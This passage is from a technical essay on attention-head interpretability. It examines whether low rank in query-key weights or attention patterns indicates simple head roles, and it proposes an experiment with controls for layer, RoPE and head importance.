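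This doesn't show that a typical unit needs all 64 or 128 dimensions. In Pythia-160M, 64 units share each set of query and key weights, and some groups have no clear theme, so the shared weights may need a high rank to serve many different functions. A minority of units that need a high rank could also account for most of the drop. To find out, one could truncate the shared weights one mode at a time and record when each unit's activation changes.

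The "low-rank" in Lorsa's name describes the value and output side, where each unit has rank 1, but the query-key side keeps the same maximum rank as an original head.

### The rank of the pattern doesn't settle it

Some studies measure the table of attention weights instead of the query-key weights. In *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, Li and Yao (2026) measured the table's stable rank, which is close to 1 when one singular value dominates. They did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 and all 144 heads of an image classifier, ViT-B/16. In each layer, they compared the heads with the highest and lowest typical stable rank. The median ratio of highest to lowest was 4.22 in GPT-2 and 4.73 in ViT-B/16.

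Heads in the same layer therefore differ substantially in how concentrated their attention patterns are. But Li and Yao don't label the heads' roles, and a pattern's rank is a poor substitute for the rank of M_h:

| Head | Rank of M_h | Rank of the pattern on n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always attends to the first token | 1 | 1 |
| Attends to the previous token, using RoPE | 1 | n − 1 |
| Attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens | 0 | n |

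All three heads follow a one-line rule, but the ranks of their attention patterns range from the lowest possible to the highest. The last row is an example from Li and Yao. If every score is zero in a model that can only look backwards, token i gives a weight of 1/i to itself and to each earlier token. Each token attends to one more token than the token before it, so no row of the attention pattern is a combination of the rows above it, and the pattern has full rank.

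Even the singular values of the scores don't determine those of the attention pattern. Suppose two heads process a 1,000-token text without a causal mask. In the first head, the first token's score with itself is 13.8, and all other scores are zero. In the second head, every score is 0.0138. Both score matrices have a single nonzero singular value, 13.8. But in the first head, the first token puts 99.9% of its attention on itself while the others attend uniformly, so the pattern has rank 2. In the second head, every token attends uniformly, so the pattern has rank 1.

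Depending on the measure, the same heads can also be described as nearly rank-one or as having hundreds of dimensions. For GPT-2 on 1,024-token texts, Li and Yao report a median stable rank of 1.18 and a median effective rank of 314, calculated from unsquared singular values. The two differ because many small singular values barely affect the stable rank but raise the effective rank a lot. For example, a table with one singular value of 1 and 1,023 of 0.013 has a stable rank of 1.17 and an effective rank of about 810.

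### Unimportant heads can look simple

Ranks from a shared budget are especially poor for finding simple heads, because they depend on how much the model relies on each head. In the earlier example, a budget of four modes gave the heads with singular values (8, 2, 1, 1) and (4, 4, 4, 4) ranks of 1 and 3. If an error in the second head harms the model only a hundredth as much as the same error in the first, the second head's modes count as 0.16 each, less than any mode of the first head. The first head then gets all four modes and the second gets none.

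Both heads attend as they did before, and the second may do the more complicated job, but it now looks like the simplest head in the model. A head can also seem unimportant, and so get a low rank under the budget, because another head does the same job or because the test tasks don't need it.

Dividing the harm from truncating a head by the harm from removing all its modes removes the effect of the head's importance. In the example, the factor of a hundredth cancels, so keeping the relative harm below 5% takes two modes in the first head and four in the second. But for a head that hardly affects the model, both harms are tiny and noisy. Comparing the head's attention before and after truncation is more reliable, because the attention changes even when the model's output doesn't.

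### How to test the link directly

A decisive test would need at least two language models, one with RoPE and one without, such as GPT-2. It could proceed as follows:

1. Measure each head's rank in several ways. These should include a squared-energy threshold on M_h, the effective rank, and a measure that accounts for real queries and keys. Record any budget-based rank separately, as a measure of importance.
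2. Have people who haven't seen the ranks label each head's role on varied text. They should be able to answer "several roles" or "unknown", and at least two people should label each head so that one can check their agreement.
3. Score simplicity separately from the role. Useful scores are how well a short program predicts the head's attention on new text, how many feature pairs contribute to its scores, and how many unrelated tasks it does.
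4. Correlate rank with simplicity among heads in the same layer, accounting for the size of their scores.
5. Truncate one head at a time, at several ranks, and check whether its role and the rest of its attention survive.

The heads that people can label are probably the simpler ones, so dropping the "unknown" heads would hide how simple heads compare with complex ones. Automatic labels can help but miss some cases. Luger and colleagues use an induction score, which is a head's average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier copy. This score detects literal copying but not the looser matching in later layers, such as matching rhymes.

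Controlling for layer is important because both rank and simplicity may change with depth. Suppose two heads in an early layer have ranks of 20 and 30, and short programs predict 80% and 90% of their attention. Two heads in a late layer have ranks of 50 and 60, and the programs predict 40% and 50%. Across all four heads, low rank goes with simplicity, but within each layer the higher-rank head is simpler.

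Small scores can also make a head with high effective rank look simple. If a head's singular values are all tiny, it attends almost uniformly, so a one-line program predicts its attention well. The spread of the head's scores on real text is a better control than the size of its weights alone, because the scores also depend on the inputs.

Models with RoPE require separate analyses because RoPE can perform part of a head's function outside M_h. In the earlier constructions, a previous-token head needed one mode with RoPE and six without it. For these models, one should also measure the interaction matrix at several distances and count the rotary pairs the head needs. If several query heads share a key, their ranks aren't independent, so the statistical test should treat them as a group.

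The truncation step should produce two numbers for each head. The role rank is the smallest rank at which the head still shows its labelled behaviour. For a previous-token head, the test could be whether it keeps 90% of its original attention to the previous token. The full rank is the smallest rank at which the head's attention on varied text stays within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of the original. If a head has a role rank of 5 and a full rank of 60, its label describes only part of what it does.

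During these measurements, the truncated head should receive the inputs it would get in the original model. The model's output alone could be misleading because another head might compensate for the truncation. A further control is to keep the same number of randomly chosen modes instead. If the head still performs its role, that role may not depend on the modes at all. In GPT-2, for example, a query bias could make a head attend to the first token even if M_h contributes nothing.

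The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Within layers, simpler heads have lower full ranks | Supports the link |
| Simple heads need as many modes as complicated ones | Refutes the link |
| The correlation appears only across layers | Depth explains it |
| Simplicity tracks the ranks of M_h but not the full ranks | The weights don't show what the head uses |
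| Role ranks are low but full ranks are high | The labels cover only part of each head's behaviour |
| Syntactic heads have low ranks but copying heads have high ones | Rank depends on how much a head must distinguish, not on the length of its rule |

The result should count as support only if it also holds in both models and for most measures of rank. With enough measures, one is likely to show a correlation by chance, so the researchers should choose the main measure in advance.

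The number of heads limits how small an effect the test can detect. With 144 heads in 12 layers, a within-layer correlation stronger than about 0.17 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 20. Comparing single-task heads with the rest is harder because few heads seem to do only one task. If there are 14, as an earlier study of GPT-2 small suggested, their average rank must differ from that of the other 130 by more than half a standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance.

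Failing to find a correlation between low rank and simplicity in a small model wouldn't refute the link. Refuting it would require an estimate precise enough to rule out any correlation large enough to be useful. Even a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9% of the variation, so many heads chosen for their low rank still wouldn't be simple.

A smaller pilot could compare previous-token heads with copying induction heads in GPT-2. Both follow a one-line rule, but an induction head has to distinguish far more tokens. If both have low full ranks, the link between short rules and low rank holds in one of its hardest cases. If the induction heads need most of their 64 modes and the previous-token heads need only a few, a short rule isn't enough to predict a low rank.
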